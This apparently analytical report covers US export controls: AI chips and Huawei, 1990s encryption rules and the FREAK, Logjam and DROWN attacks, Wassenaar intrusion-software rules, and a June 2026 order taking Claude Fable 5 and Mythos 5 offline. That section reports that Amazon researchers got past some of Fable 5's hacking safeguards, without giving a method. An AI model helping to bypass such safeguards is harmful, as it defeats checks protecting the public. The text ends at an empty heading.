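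The critics' case is also weaker if Huawei can sell every chip it can make, because losing Nvidia as a competitor would then let it charge higher prices but not make more chips. The extra money could still pay for new factories and better designs, but whether that would make Huawei independent depends on what its suppliers can produce.

#### Self-sufficiency

Chinese companies cannot at present produce enough high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI added up the memory that Huawei could get from each source and arrived at an estimate of 1.5 million chips for 2026. About 750,000 of them use a slower kind of memory that Chinese companies make in quantity. Another 430,000 use South Korean memory, either from a stockpile or smuggled in during 2025. Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory is enough for only about 240,000 chips, and newly smuggled memory for another 80,000.

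Much of Huawei's earlier output also contained foreign parts. Engineers who took apart its best chip of 2025 found processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea. TSMC made nearly three million of these processors in 2023 and 2024, in breach of American controls. Epoch AI expects the stockpiles to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its compute output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's until 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times China's domestic supply of that memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

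Huawei's chips are individually weaker than Nvidia's. Its main manufacturer, the Chinese company SMIC, cannot pack transistors as tightly as TSMC because it lacks the best machines. To compensate, Huawei puts more silicon into each package and connects more chips together. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips, compared with 72 in a comparable Nvidia rack. Epoch AI thinks Huawei competes best in building such systems, but expects its chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

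Some evidence supports the critics. Memory bandwidth often matters more than raw processing power for running a finished model, and Epoch AI calculates that Huawei's newest chip may offer as much bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's. The calculation assumes that Huawei's chip costs $20,000, about half the price of Nvidia's. Huawei has also beaten skeptics' forecasts before. McGuire's central forecast for 2025 was 400,000 chips, with 800,000 as the case for wild success, and Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made 800,000. Even so, Huawei will produce less than 4 percent of Nvidia's compute in 2026, and no more than 6 percent at the top of Epoch AI's range.

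Balbontin's telecoms history suggests what chip controls could lead to later. Huawei's share of the world market for network equipment rose by two percentage points between 2018 and 2024, despite the American campaign against it, and the company says it replaced more than 13,000 foreign components in its products. However, a company can build a competitive mobile network without the world's densest chips, but it cannot yet train a frontier model efficiently without them. A Brookings essay warns that Huawei's phones and networks abroad could also draw foreign customers to its data centre chips. The essay acknowledges that this advantage will matter only if American chips are not much better than Huawei's, and so far they are much better.

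### Three million H200s

McGuire's strongest calculation concerns what would happen if Washington stopped restricting chips such as the H200. He supposes that Nvidia sold China three million of them in 2026, about 9 percent of the compute it would produce that year. To compare this with Huawei's output, it helps to convert Huawei's chips into H200s. The Ascend 910C, its best chip of 2025, has about 80 percent of an H200's processing power on paper, and the newer Ascend 950 has about half. McGuire's central forecast for 2026 is half a million of each, which makes 400,000 plus 250,000, or 650,000 H200s. His high forecast doubles every number:

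| Year | Huawei chips, central forecast | Equivalent in H200s | High forecast, in H200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 400,000 | 320,000 | 640,000 |
| 2026 | 1,000,000 | 650,000 | 1,300,000 |
| 2027 | 2,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Total | 3,400,000 | 1,970,000 | 3,940,000 |

In one year, Nvidia would have supplied China with 50 percent more than Huawei would make in three years under the central forecast, and more than Huawei would make in any one year under the high forecast. McGuire concludes that China could not match that supply from its own factories until 2028 or 2029. If four big Chinese companies had shared the chips equally, each could have built a data centre nearly three times the size of the largest then running. If anything, the comparison overstates Huawei's position, because DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C delivers only 60 percent of the performance of Nvidia's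 H100, a close relative of the H200.

Applying the same conversion to Epoch AI's more recent estimate gives Huawei the equivalent of about 880,000 H200s in 2026. That is between McGuire's two forecasts, and three million H200s would still be 3.4 times as many.

McGuire's scenario assumes sales of three million chips, far more than the US government approved. Companies applied to sell more than 3.4 million H200s and comparable chips from AMD, Nvidia's American rival, to buyers with Chinese ties. The Commerce Department had approved only 879,868 by 11 May 2026, according to House committee figures reported in ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). That is almost exactly Huawei's output for the year, measured in H200 equivalents, so delivering every approved chip would have doubled China's new supply, while McGuire's scenario would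 have more than quadrupled it. Nvidia calls its actual shipments "limited", and James adds that ByteDance and Tencent had to keep most of their allowances outside mainland China. The calculation is a sound estimate of what unrestricted sales might do, but it greatly overstates the effect of the H200 policy.

McGuire also has to assume that the H200s would add to Huawei's chips rather than replace them. That is reasonable as long as memory limits Huawei's output, but it would become less so if Huawei had unsold chips.

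### The shortage and the models

The chip shortage does affect Chinese laboratories. DeepSeek has said several times that access to compute is its biggest constraint. When McGuire wrote, the most recent of these statements was in a technical paper of December 2025, and American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese counterparts. McGuire attributes the difference mostly to China's lack of chips.

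Yet the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by months, a much smaller gap than the one in hardware. Chinese companies bought H20s while that was legal and rented Nvidia chips in other countries, and some used smuggled ones. They have also become good at saving compute. One way is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. The stronger model's developer has already spent the compute to find out how to solve the problems, and the imitator can learn the results with far less. American officials accuse Chinese companies of doing this to American models on a large scale. Distillation helps a laboratory follow closely but does much less to help it overtake, because someone else has to train the stronger model first.

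Critics take the small gap as proof that the controls failed. Supporters can reply that without the controls there might be no gap at all, so its size alone does not show whether they worked. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, takes a middle position, arguing that DeepSeek's success partly reflects failures in how Washington first applied the controls, and that controls can at best slow China down. Even that would require stopping large-scale smuggling and keeping Huawei and SMIC from offering a real alternative to Nvidia, and the think tank expects both to be very hard.

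The gap between models also doesn't measure a country's capacity to run them. A laboratory needs chips to train a model, and many more to run it for millions of users or in thousands of simultaneous copies. A country whose best model is only a few months behind may still be able to use it much less.

The military aim is the hardest to judge. An army that wants to analyse satellite pictures or guide drones may need only a few thousand chips, which smugglers can supply. Controls work better against a laboratory that wants hundreds of thousands. Washington also applied its own reasoning inconsistently. Its H200 approvals included 272,000 chips for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, and the Pentagon has identified all four as having ties to the Chinese military.

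### Smuggled chips and rented ones

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chip production, maintains that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China (Patel, Doug and colleagues, *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, November 2026). An AI server draws roughly 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, so this would mean about 750,000 to a million chips. Even if they were all as old as the H100, they would provide about as much compute as Huawei's entire 2026 chip output.

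Some of the evidence comes from public trade statistics. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, SemiAnalysis, 2026) compares the figures of Taiwan, where companies assemble many of the servers, with those of China. China reports 75 times as much in server imports from Taiwan as Taiwan reports in exports to China. The gap is mostly a difference in record-keeping, because China records where a product was made and Taiwan records where it was sent. A server that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and on to China appears as an import from Taiwan in Chinese records and as an export to Malaysia in Taiwanese ones. But the prices look suspicious. Servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary machines. *No Red Flags* estimates this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026.

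These trade records don't show what was in each box. The category includes ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China, but cheap machines would lower the average price, so the rest would have to be even more expensive than average. SemiAnalysis sells the detailed data behind its estimate and has a commercial interest in large findings. Its total for chips in China is only one informed estimate, but the prices make it hard to believe that smuggling is trivial.

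Renting chips was mostly legal. The bureau held that a chip for a Chinese-owned data centre needed a licence in any country, and Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) guidance repeated this in May. But a Chinese laboratory could rent time on chips owned by a Malaysian or Singaporean company. Patel and colleagues thought this arrangement was good for the United States because American companies earned the profits, and Washington could watch what the laboratories were doing and cut them off almost at once. They also argued that it gave Chinese companies slightly less reason to adopt Huawei's chips, and that American start-ups benefited from the open-weight models that Chinese laboratories trained on the rented machines.

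The objection is that the controls were supposed to stop Chinese laboratories from training frontier models, which they can do as well on rented chips as on chips they own. Cutting off access also does little once a laboratory has its trained model. After the November rule, SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to move training to China and use foreign data centres to run the finished models. Washington would then be able to monitor less of their work and Huawei would have more customers, though the laboratories would have fewer chips overall.

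### Retaliation and the cost of changing course

China has responded with export controls of its own. On 3 December 2024, a day after Washington restricted high-bandwidth memory, it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips, optics and munitions. It suspended the ban in November 2025 during a trade truce. When the remote-access rule came out a year later, China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures if Washington enforced it (Stanciuc, 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*). Such threats matter because Nvidia, Dell, Microsoft and the other big American companies all have Chinese firms in their supply chains. Retaliation is a harm caused by the controls themselves, and a consistent policy might have provoked it too.

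Repeated changes in policy did further harm. Nvidia took a $5 billion charge in 2025 because the government allowed the H20 chip, banned it and then allowed it again. If the October 2023 rule had banned the chip from the start, Nvidia would not have built up a stock, and if Washington had permitted it throughout, Nvidia would have sold that stock. Chinese buyers also learned from the ban that American supplies could stop without warning, and its reversal three months later did not change that. The sequence is a problem both for those who want China to depend on American chips and for those who want to keep chips from China.

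The worldwide rule of January 2025 did the opposite kind of harm, because the government left it on the books but didn't enforce it. Companies in Southeast Asia built data centres for Chinese tenants while the old rule lapsed and no replacement came. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report, describes billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips going to data centres that Chinese AI companies used. The November 2026 rule then gave the owners 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or lose access to future chips. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary of the firm's work. A good part of that business would not have existed if Washington had enforced a rule from the start.

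The Commerce Department did not seem to have settled on an aim either. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said the head of the export bureau had pressed staff to speed up the approvals. Yet Nvidia complained that the review had taken more than half a year. When the remote-access rule appeared, the department announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations said they had never seen a rule of this kind that the bureau had not written itself. On his way to meet China's president, Xi Jinping, Trump said of his divided officials that "they both are acceptable but they are different views".

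### Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil

The countries that now need licences are suffering some of the harm from a dispute between two others. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and that Dell and Supermicro told customers there that they could not deliver machines the customers had already ordered. Data centre owners with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks have paused loans for related projects. Servers already on their way when the rule took effect have until 21 December to arrive.

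The exemption for American companies shifts business towards them. Microsoft or Amazon can bring advanced chips into a data centre in Malaysia if the exporter files the required reports, but a Malaysian company has to apply for a licence and wait. The US government's stated reason is the risk that chips will be sent on to China, and it can punish an American parent company more easily. But local companies with no Chinese customers will face the same licence requirement and delays because of the conduct of those that have them.

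Brazil is subject to the same licence requirement, but the reported halt in shipments covers only the Asian countries, and the trade figures that Nanos and colleagues use point to Malaysia and Indonesia. Brazilian companies face delay and uncertainty, although the evidence of smuggling is much weaker for Brazil than for Southeast Asia.

Governments in these countries cannot easily copy the French, who built satellites without American parts, because Huawei has few chips to spare. McGuire calculated that the 35,000 Nvidia processors Washington planned to let the United Arab Emirates buy in 2025 had as much processing power as half of Huawei's output that year, even using his high forecast for Huawei. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion also risk import restrictions and tougher licensing. In the short run, therefore, the five countries have little choice but to comply. But they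 have a reason to welcome Huawei once it can deliver, and a licence system that treats honest buyers badly would give them a stronger one.

### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Huawei's output over the next two years is the most useful test. If Huawei had to depend on Chinese high-bandwidth memory and still reached a tenth of Nvidia's compute by 2028, the controls on machines and memory would be failing, and the final step in the critics' argument would look much more likely. If it stayed near 1 percent of Nvidia's compute, a protected market would have brought Huawei revenue without giving China enough chips. Someone has to keep taking the chips apart as well as counting them, because stockpiled and smuggled parts can make Huawei look more independent than it is.

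In December 2025 McGuire found no evidence of a data centre outside China that a Chinese company owned and had filled with a large cluster of AI chips. If a few appeared, particularly in the five countries under the new licence rule, they would support Brookings' fear that Washington is handing foreign markets to Huawei.

The licence deadline of February 2027 creates something close to an experiment, because some Chinese laboratories have relied heavily on rented foreign chips while others have trained mostly at home. A difference-in-differences study could compare how the two groups' models improve before and after the deadline. If the renters fell behind the others, that would suggest compute controls had slowed them. The comparison would be imperfect because Chinese laboratories publish many of their models, so a laboratory that lost its chips could still learn from one that had kept them.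 Smuggling and distillation could also distort the results. The study would take a year or more, and the US government would have to leave the rule unchanged during that time.

Evidence of how the controls have affected China's military may never become public. Chinese officers know which chips they use and whether a shortage has delayed anything, and American intelligence agencies may know some of this.

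## Encryption weakened for export in the 1990s

Until January 2000 the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Officials wanted to keep the technology from foreign adversaries, as they now do with AI chips. But anyone can copy a program, and millions of ordinary businesses wanted encryption. The government compromised by letting companies sell encryption abroad if it was weak. Programmers built the weak version into the software that secures the web, and much of it was still there 15 years after the rule ended.

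### Why encryption counted as a weapon

After the Second World War nearly all buyers of encryption equipment were governments and armies, so the United States put it on the State Department's Munitions List. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, advised on which exports to allow. Each export licence covered a named product and a named customer, and getting one could take months. Diffie and Landau (2005) write in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that officials could refuse a licence even if the buyer could easily get the same thing elsewhere. Diffie helped to invent the cryptography that internet commerce relies on. Both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer maker with an interest in looser rules.

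Banks could get strong encryption for moving money, because officials wanted a safe financial system. In 1992, the NSA and the industry agreed that other mass-market software could be exported with little delay if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. The longer "public" keys, which two computers use to agree on a secret key, could have at most 512 bits. The software also had to prevent users from strengthening the encryption. A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government, could find no technical reason for choosing 40 bits. Its report, *Export Controls* (1996), suggests that the number was probably a political compromise.

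### Forty bits and 128

A bit is a 0 or a 1, so each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. An attacker with no better method has to try them one by one. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did this to a 40-bit key with one $83,000 computer, which tested about 830,000 keys a second. The search took eight days. At the same speed, trying every key of each length would take:

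| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 15 days |
| 56 bits | 72,000 trillion | 2,750 years |
| 128 bits | 340 trillion trillion trillion | 13 trillion trillion years |

Attackers could also buy faster machines. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, spent $250,000 on a computer that broke a 56-bit key in less than three days. But a machine a billion times faster than the student's would still need 13,000 trillion years to try every 128-bit key.

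Experts warned at the time that 40-bit keys were too short. IEEE's *Minimal key lengths for symmetric ciphers for commercial security* (1996) summarises the advice of Diffie and six other specialists hired by a software industry group. They recommended at least 75 bits for data that needed protection then, and 90 bits for data that had to stay secret for 20 years.

Public keys need to be much longer than symmetric keys because attackers can break them without trying every possible key. In RSA, the most common public-key system of the time, the public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who finds those primes can work out the private key. Researchers first found the primes for a 512-bit RSA key in 1999.

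### What the government gained

President Clinton's 1996 memorandum *Encryption Export Policy* argued that encryption abroad could damage national security and that criminals who used it could endanger Americans. Intelligence officials accepted that they would eventually lose access to more and more messages, but they wanted to delay that loss. Export licence applications also showed them what American companies were developing.

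The rules probably did slow the use of encryption worldwide for a time. The National Research Council's committee concluded that they had, because American companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales and few foreign companies offered general software with encryption built in. Even weak encryption would have hampered the NSA if enough people had used it. Diffie and Landau explain that interception equipment has a fraction of a second to decide whether a message is worth recording, which is not enough time to break a key first.

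The rules had less effect on the most important targets. Major powers made their own encryption, and a security company's survey had found 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996. Few people abroad used encryption, but the committee could not tell how much of this was due to the rules, because few Americans encrypted their messages either, although they were free to.

The intelligence the NSA gained from messages that stronger software would have hidden is still secret. Diffie and Landau opposed the export controls but judged that the controls had achieved their purpose for 40 of their 50 years. For most of that time few civilians needed encryption, so the policy did little harm. In the 1990s the internet made the policy more harmful and the rules easier to evade.

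### Weaker security at home

Americans could buy encryption of any strength, but the export rules weakened what companies sold them. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Many companies sold only a weak version, because selling two cost more and foreign customers would have realized that theirs was inferior. Netscape offered two versions of its web browser, but the strong one was so hard to get that most Americans used the version meant for foreigners.

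The rules also affected software they were not meant to restrict. Officials had decided that Kerberos, a system for verifying computer users' identities, was harmless to export. But it could also encrypt messages, so most websites that distributed it removed all the encryption code, including the part that verified identities. In another case reported to the committee, intruders in China copied files from an American company's customer support office. Encryption would have limited the damage, but the rules had made it hard to install because a Chinese company owned the site.

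### How the rules ended

Export rules became difficult to enforce once people could publish software online. Philip Zimmermann wrote Pretty Good Privacy, an email encryption program with keys far longer than the rules allowed. A federal grand jury investigated for more than a year before dropping the case. LMG Security's *Washington Calls AI a Weapon* (2026) cites the episode in its account of the June 2026 order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. During the investigation, MIT Press printed the program's code as a book, in a typeface that computers could easily scan, and the government did not object. Officials claimed the power to control electronic code but not printed code. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish encryption code online and won twice, but the government changed its rules before a larger panel of judges could rehear the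 case.

In late 1996 Clinton moved most encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list. For the next two years companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop systems that would let the authorities recover users' keys. The administration dropped that condition for 56-bit products in 1998, and from 14 January 2000 key length hardly affected whether a product could be exported. Congress had been close to a vote on a bill that would have had a similar effect.

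### FREAK and Logjam

By then the weak keys were part of the web's security protocol, which produces the padlock in a browser's address bar. Its designers had included "export" modes in SSL 3.0 in 1996 and its successor, TLS 1.0, in 1999. With the next version they told programmers to stop using these modes, but many server operators kept them so that old browsers could still connect. Up-to-date browsers no longer requested the weak modes, so keeping them seemed harmless.

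In March 2015 researchers in France and at Microsoft showed that it was not. Their attack, FREAK, works against someone whose internet traffic passes through a network that the attacker controls, such as a public Wi-Fi hotspot:

1. The browser asks a website for normal encryption, but the attacker changes the request to one for export encryption.
2. The server sends back a 512-bit key.
3. The browser should reject a key it did not ask for, but a bug makes it accept.
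4. The attacker breaks the key and can then read or alter the traffic, while the user sees an ordinary secure connection.

Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues found the bug by sending browsers and servers messages in the wrong order (*A Messy State of the Union*, 2017). The affected browsers included Safari, Internet Explorer and Chrome on Android phones. Breaking a 512-bit key took a few hours on rented computers, and many servers reused the same key for days. Researchers broke the key for the NSA's public website for about $100 and inserted content into the page, according to Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015). This did not let them into the agency's own network.

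Logjam, which researchers announced two months later, achieves much the same through Diffie-Hellman, another way for two computers to agree on a key. The fault was in the protocol itself. The server signs its weak key, but the signature does not cover the type of encryption chosen, so the browser can't tell that the key came from an export mode. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) explains that the attacker can do most of the computation in advance, because 92 percent of the vulnerable popular sites used one of two prime numbers. After a week of calculations for each prime, the team could break an individual connection in about 70 seconds.

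A third attack, DROWN, followed in 2016. It used the export modes of SSL 2.0, a protocol from 1995, to attack connections that used modern encryption. The researchers scanned the internet to count how many sites were open to each attack:

| Attack | Announced | Vulnerable sites among the million most popular (percent) | Vulnerable servers with certificates that browsers trust (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
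| FREAK | March 2015 | 9.6 | 36.7 |
| Logjam | May 2015 | 8.4 | 3.4 |
| DROWN | March 2016 | 25 | 22 |

Both columns include only sites and servers that offered encrypted connections. The FREAK figures come from Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) at the University of Michigan, and the DROWN figures come from Adrian's *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (2016). A FREAK attack also required the victim to use a faulty browser. About 18 percent of 1.2 million visits to a test page came from faulty browsers, though the page's visitors were not typical users.

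These figures measure exposure to attack, but the scans could not show whether criminals or spies had used the weakness before 2015, so nobody can calculate the harm. Most website owners acted quickly once they learned of it, and the share of trusted servers that accepted export RSA keys fell from 36.7 to 6.5 percent in a week and to 1.8 percent a year later.

The Logjam team also found reason to doubt that the NSA still needed weakened keys. They estimated that $13 million of special hardware could do the preparatory work for one ordinary 1,024-bit prime in a year. Breaking the most common such prime would expose about two thirds of the private networks that companies use to connect their offices and staff. Leaked NSA documents are consistent with the agency having done this, but don't prove it.

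### A bug with a law behind it

Most people who heard of FREAK in 2015 knew it as a software fault. *Time to make you secure from FREAK Vulnerability* (Paganini, 2015) introduced it as a major new flaw that exposed users of Apple and Google devices. The public register of security flaws listed it as a bug in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and the remedy was an update. Specialists knew the history, and the "E" in FREAK stands for "export", but people updating Safari on their phones had little reason to connect the flaw to a State Department rule from 1992.

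The link to that rule is unusually easy to prove. Economists can only estimate how many satellites American companies would have sold without export controls, but here the software contains the evidence. Its programmers labelled the weak modes "EXPORT" and had no other reason to write them. Without the rule, the server would have had no 512-bit export key to send, and the browser's bug could not have led to this attack. Adrian says FREAK would not have existed if the government had lifted the rule before the designers drafted SSL 3.0.

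Programmers and website owners still deserve part of the blame. They could have removed the weak modes at any time after January 2000, and the export rules did not require browsers to accept keys they had not requested. Beurdouche and colleagues found serious faults in six of the eight encryption libraries they tested. One allowed an attacker to impersonate any website to a Java program without using export keys. The web would still have had security holes without the export rules, but fewer of them.

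The officials who wrote the rules assumed that only the NSA could break the keys. That was doubtful even in 1996, when a student could do it in eight days, and by 2015 almost anyone could afford to break a 512-bit key. Adrian and colleagues conclude that governments should not deliberately weaken encryption. Repealing a rule does not remove the code that thousands of companies have written to comply with it.

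### The 2013 controls on intrusion software

Export rules caused trouble for computer security again in 2013. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced the West's Cold War export committee in the 1990s, is a group of about 40 countries that agree on lists of military and dual-use goods to control and apply them through their own laws. Activists had found that European companies such as Gamma and Hacking Team were selling spyware to governments that used it against dissidents. In December 2013 the members agreed to a British proposal to control the tools behind such software.

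The agreement defined "intrusion software" as software that evades a device's monitoring or defeats its protections, and that either extracts data or makes a program run instructions from outside. Members controlled the export of systems that create, deliver or operate intrusion software, and of the technical knowledge needed to develop it. They did not control the software itself, because a traveller with an infected phone would then have been an exporter.

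Security researchers do many of the same things as spies. To prove that a program has a flaw, a researcher often writes code that defeats its protections and makes it run instructions supplied from outside. Companies also pay testers to break into their networks with similar tools. Under the 2013 wording, a researcher who sent the details of a flaw to a foreign software maker could be exporting controlled technology, and so could a company that asked colleagues abroad for help during an attack.

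The Commerce Department published a draft American version in May 2015. It received more than 260 comments, most of them critical, and withdrew the draft to rewrite it. Other members had already adopted the controls. That autumn Hewlett-Packard pulled out of a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo, where researchers disclose flaws for prizes, because it was legally difficult to move the results out of Japan. Most of the recorded harm came from people avoiding useful work like this for fear of breaking the rules.

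The United States went back to the other members with security experts in its delegation. In December 2017 they agreed to exempt people who report flaws or respond to attacks from the controls on technical knowledge. They also narrowed the software controls from anything that communicates with intrusion software to tools for its "command and control". The American rule took effect in March 2022, with a broad exception for ordinary security work.

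The original aim was reasonable, and the controls had some effect on the companies that prompted them. In 2016 Italy withdrew Hacking Team's general export licence, so the company had to seek approval for individual sales outside the European Union. But a licence rule stops spyware only if the government in charge is willing to refuse licences. Israel, which isn't a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement but follows its control lists, approved foreign sales of NSO Group's Pegasus, which several governments then used against journalists.

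## The order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls against an AI model for the first time. It ordered Anthropic, a San Francisco company, to keep its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from all foreigners unless it had a licence. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched the models off for everyone. The order stayed in force for 18 days. It cut off American security teams the same evening, whereas the encryption rules of the 1990s took years to harm Americans' security.

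### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that block most requests connected with hacking. It offered Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small number of trusted organisations that use it to defend software, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

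On Thursday evening Amazon told the government that its researchers had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. At least five other companies also called officials that night or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. On Friday officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A person at Anthropic told Axios that in a 1 p.m. call the company was given 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. its customers had lost access.

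Anthropic's technical staff met officials in Washington the following Monday. On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, let the company supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. He kept Fable 5 barred and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models.

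| Dates in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | The public | Trusted partners |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | Approved US organisations |
| From 1 July | The public | Approved US organisations, with others to follow |

### A nationality rule for a website

The Commerce Department usually publishes changes to its export rules, as it did for AI chips. It can also privately send one company an "is informed" letter, which takes effect at once and requires a licence for a particular export. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the State, Defense and Energy departments did not have to approve such a letter, although they review ordinary licence applications. According to S&P Global (2026), he confirmed that no other agency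 had conducted a review.

Lutnick relied on a regulation covering exports that military intelligence services in countries such as China, Russia and Venezuela might use. He also relied on an emerging technology provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which the department had never used before, according to an export control expert cited in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Lutnick wrote that officials feared these military intelligence services might get hold of the models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that he did not explain what the services would use them for. He required a licence for every country, including allies.

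The nationality rule comes from older kinds of export. If an engineer in Texas hands controlled technology to a foreign colleague, the law treats this as an export to the colleague's home country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". A factory can comply because it knows who works there, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check the nationality of its online users. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners living in the United States, except permanent residents.

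Many requests also reach Claude through other companies' software. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned clients in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that a sales platform or coding tool might automatically pass a foreign employee's request to a barred model. Lutnick had threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), so Anthropic could not risk misidentifying some of its users.

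Lutnick seems to have wanted a complete shutdown. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, by the AI blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report of a phone call that evening in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Lutnick that the order meant the company could not have the model out. Lutnick replied, "That's the point."

It is doubtful whether answering a question over the internet is an export, because the user never receives the model's weights, the trained numbers needed to run a copy. According to the Harvard essay, the bureau decided in 2016 that seeing an item briefly, or having potential access to technology, did not necessarily amount to a "release" of it. The deemed-export rule also leaves out object code, the machine-readable form of a program, although engineers can laboriously work back from it to the original. The government could answer that foreign laboratories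 copy American models by distillation, which needs only the models' answers. According to the essay, this argument is unconvincing because distillation resembles the laborious copying that the bureau already tolerates for object code.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the legal authority plausible because some of a model's answers could count as controlled technology, for example if they helped someone develop hacking tools. But Lutnick had barred the models, not particular answers, and Rozenshtein thinks a ban on all foreign use would have to rest on the claim that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export law to remote use of American technology, which suggests its members doubted that existing law covered it. The Commerce Department also still let Chinese laboratories rent Nvidia chips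 from Malaysian companies, so for 18 days a Chinese laboratory could lawfully use those chips to train a rival to Fable 5 while a British hospital could not use Fable 5 at all.

On 18 June four House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick, asking for his evidence and whether he had followed the consultation and public notice process in the 2018 act (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"*, 2026). A legal technology company sued on 23 June. Thezvi thought that Anthropic would probably win its own lawsuit if a judge considered the substance, but that suing would end its chance of a settlement.

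### The administration's account

David Sacks, a co-chair of President Trump's council of science and technology advisers and former White House AI chief, gave the government's side on X the day after the shutdown. He wrote that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had found a way past the safeguards that separate Fable 5 from Mythos 5. According to Sacks, officials asked Amodei to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and he refused. Sacks wrote that the administration then imposed the controls "reluctantly" and wanted to lift them as soon as Anthropic fixed the fault.

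Sacks also accused Anthropic of inconsistency. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he argued that the company had itself lobbied the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon, so a flaw that let the public use one could hardly be minor. He denied any link to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The government had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

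Other officials also described the order as a last resort. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Amodei on one call that he was making a bad decision. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that nothing would have happened if Anthropic had paused access or moved to fix the fault instead of dismissing it. In July Kessler told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He said assessing models was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department.

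The administration had a reasonable case for acting quickly. Anthropic considered Fable 5 safe to release because of its safeguards. When officials learned that someone had bypassed some of them, they could not know in the first few hours how much further an attacker might go. Withdrawing a three-day-old model for a few days would also have done fairly little harm.

Some of what officials did is harder to explain. They also barred Mythos 5, although Amazon's finding concerned the safeguards on Fable 5 and Anthropic had already chosen who could use Mythos 5. They imposed no such controls on OpenAI's models because, an administration official said, no other model had passed the level Mythos set. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic. Semafor reported that officials also suspected a Chinese-linked group of having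 used the model. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this in their talks, and thezvi cites a later Verge report that the suspicion came from confusion with an incident weeks earlier.

### Anthropic's account

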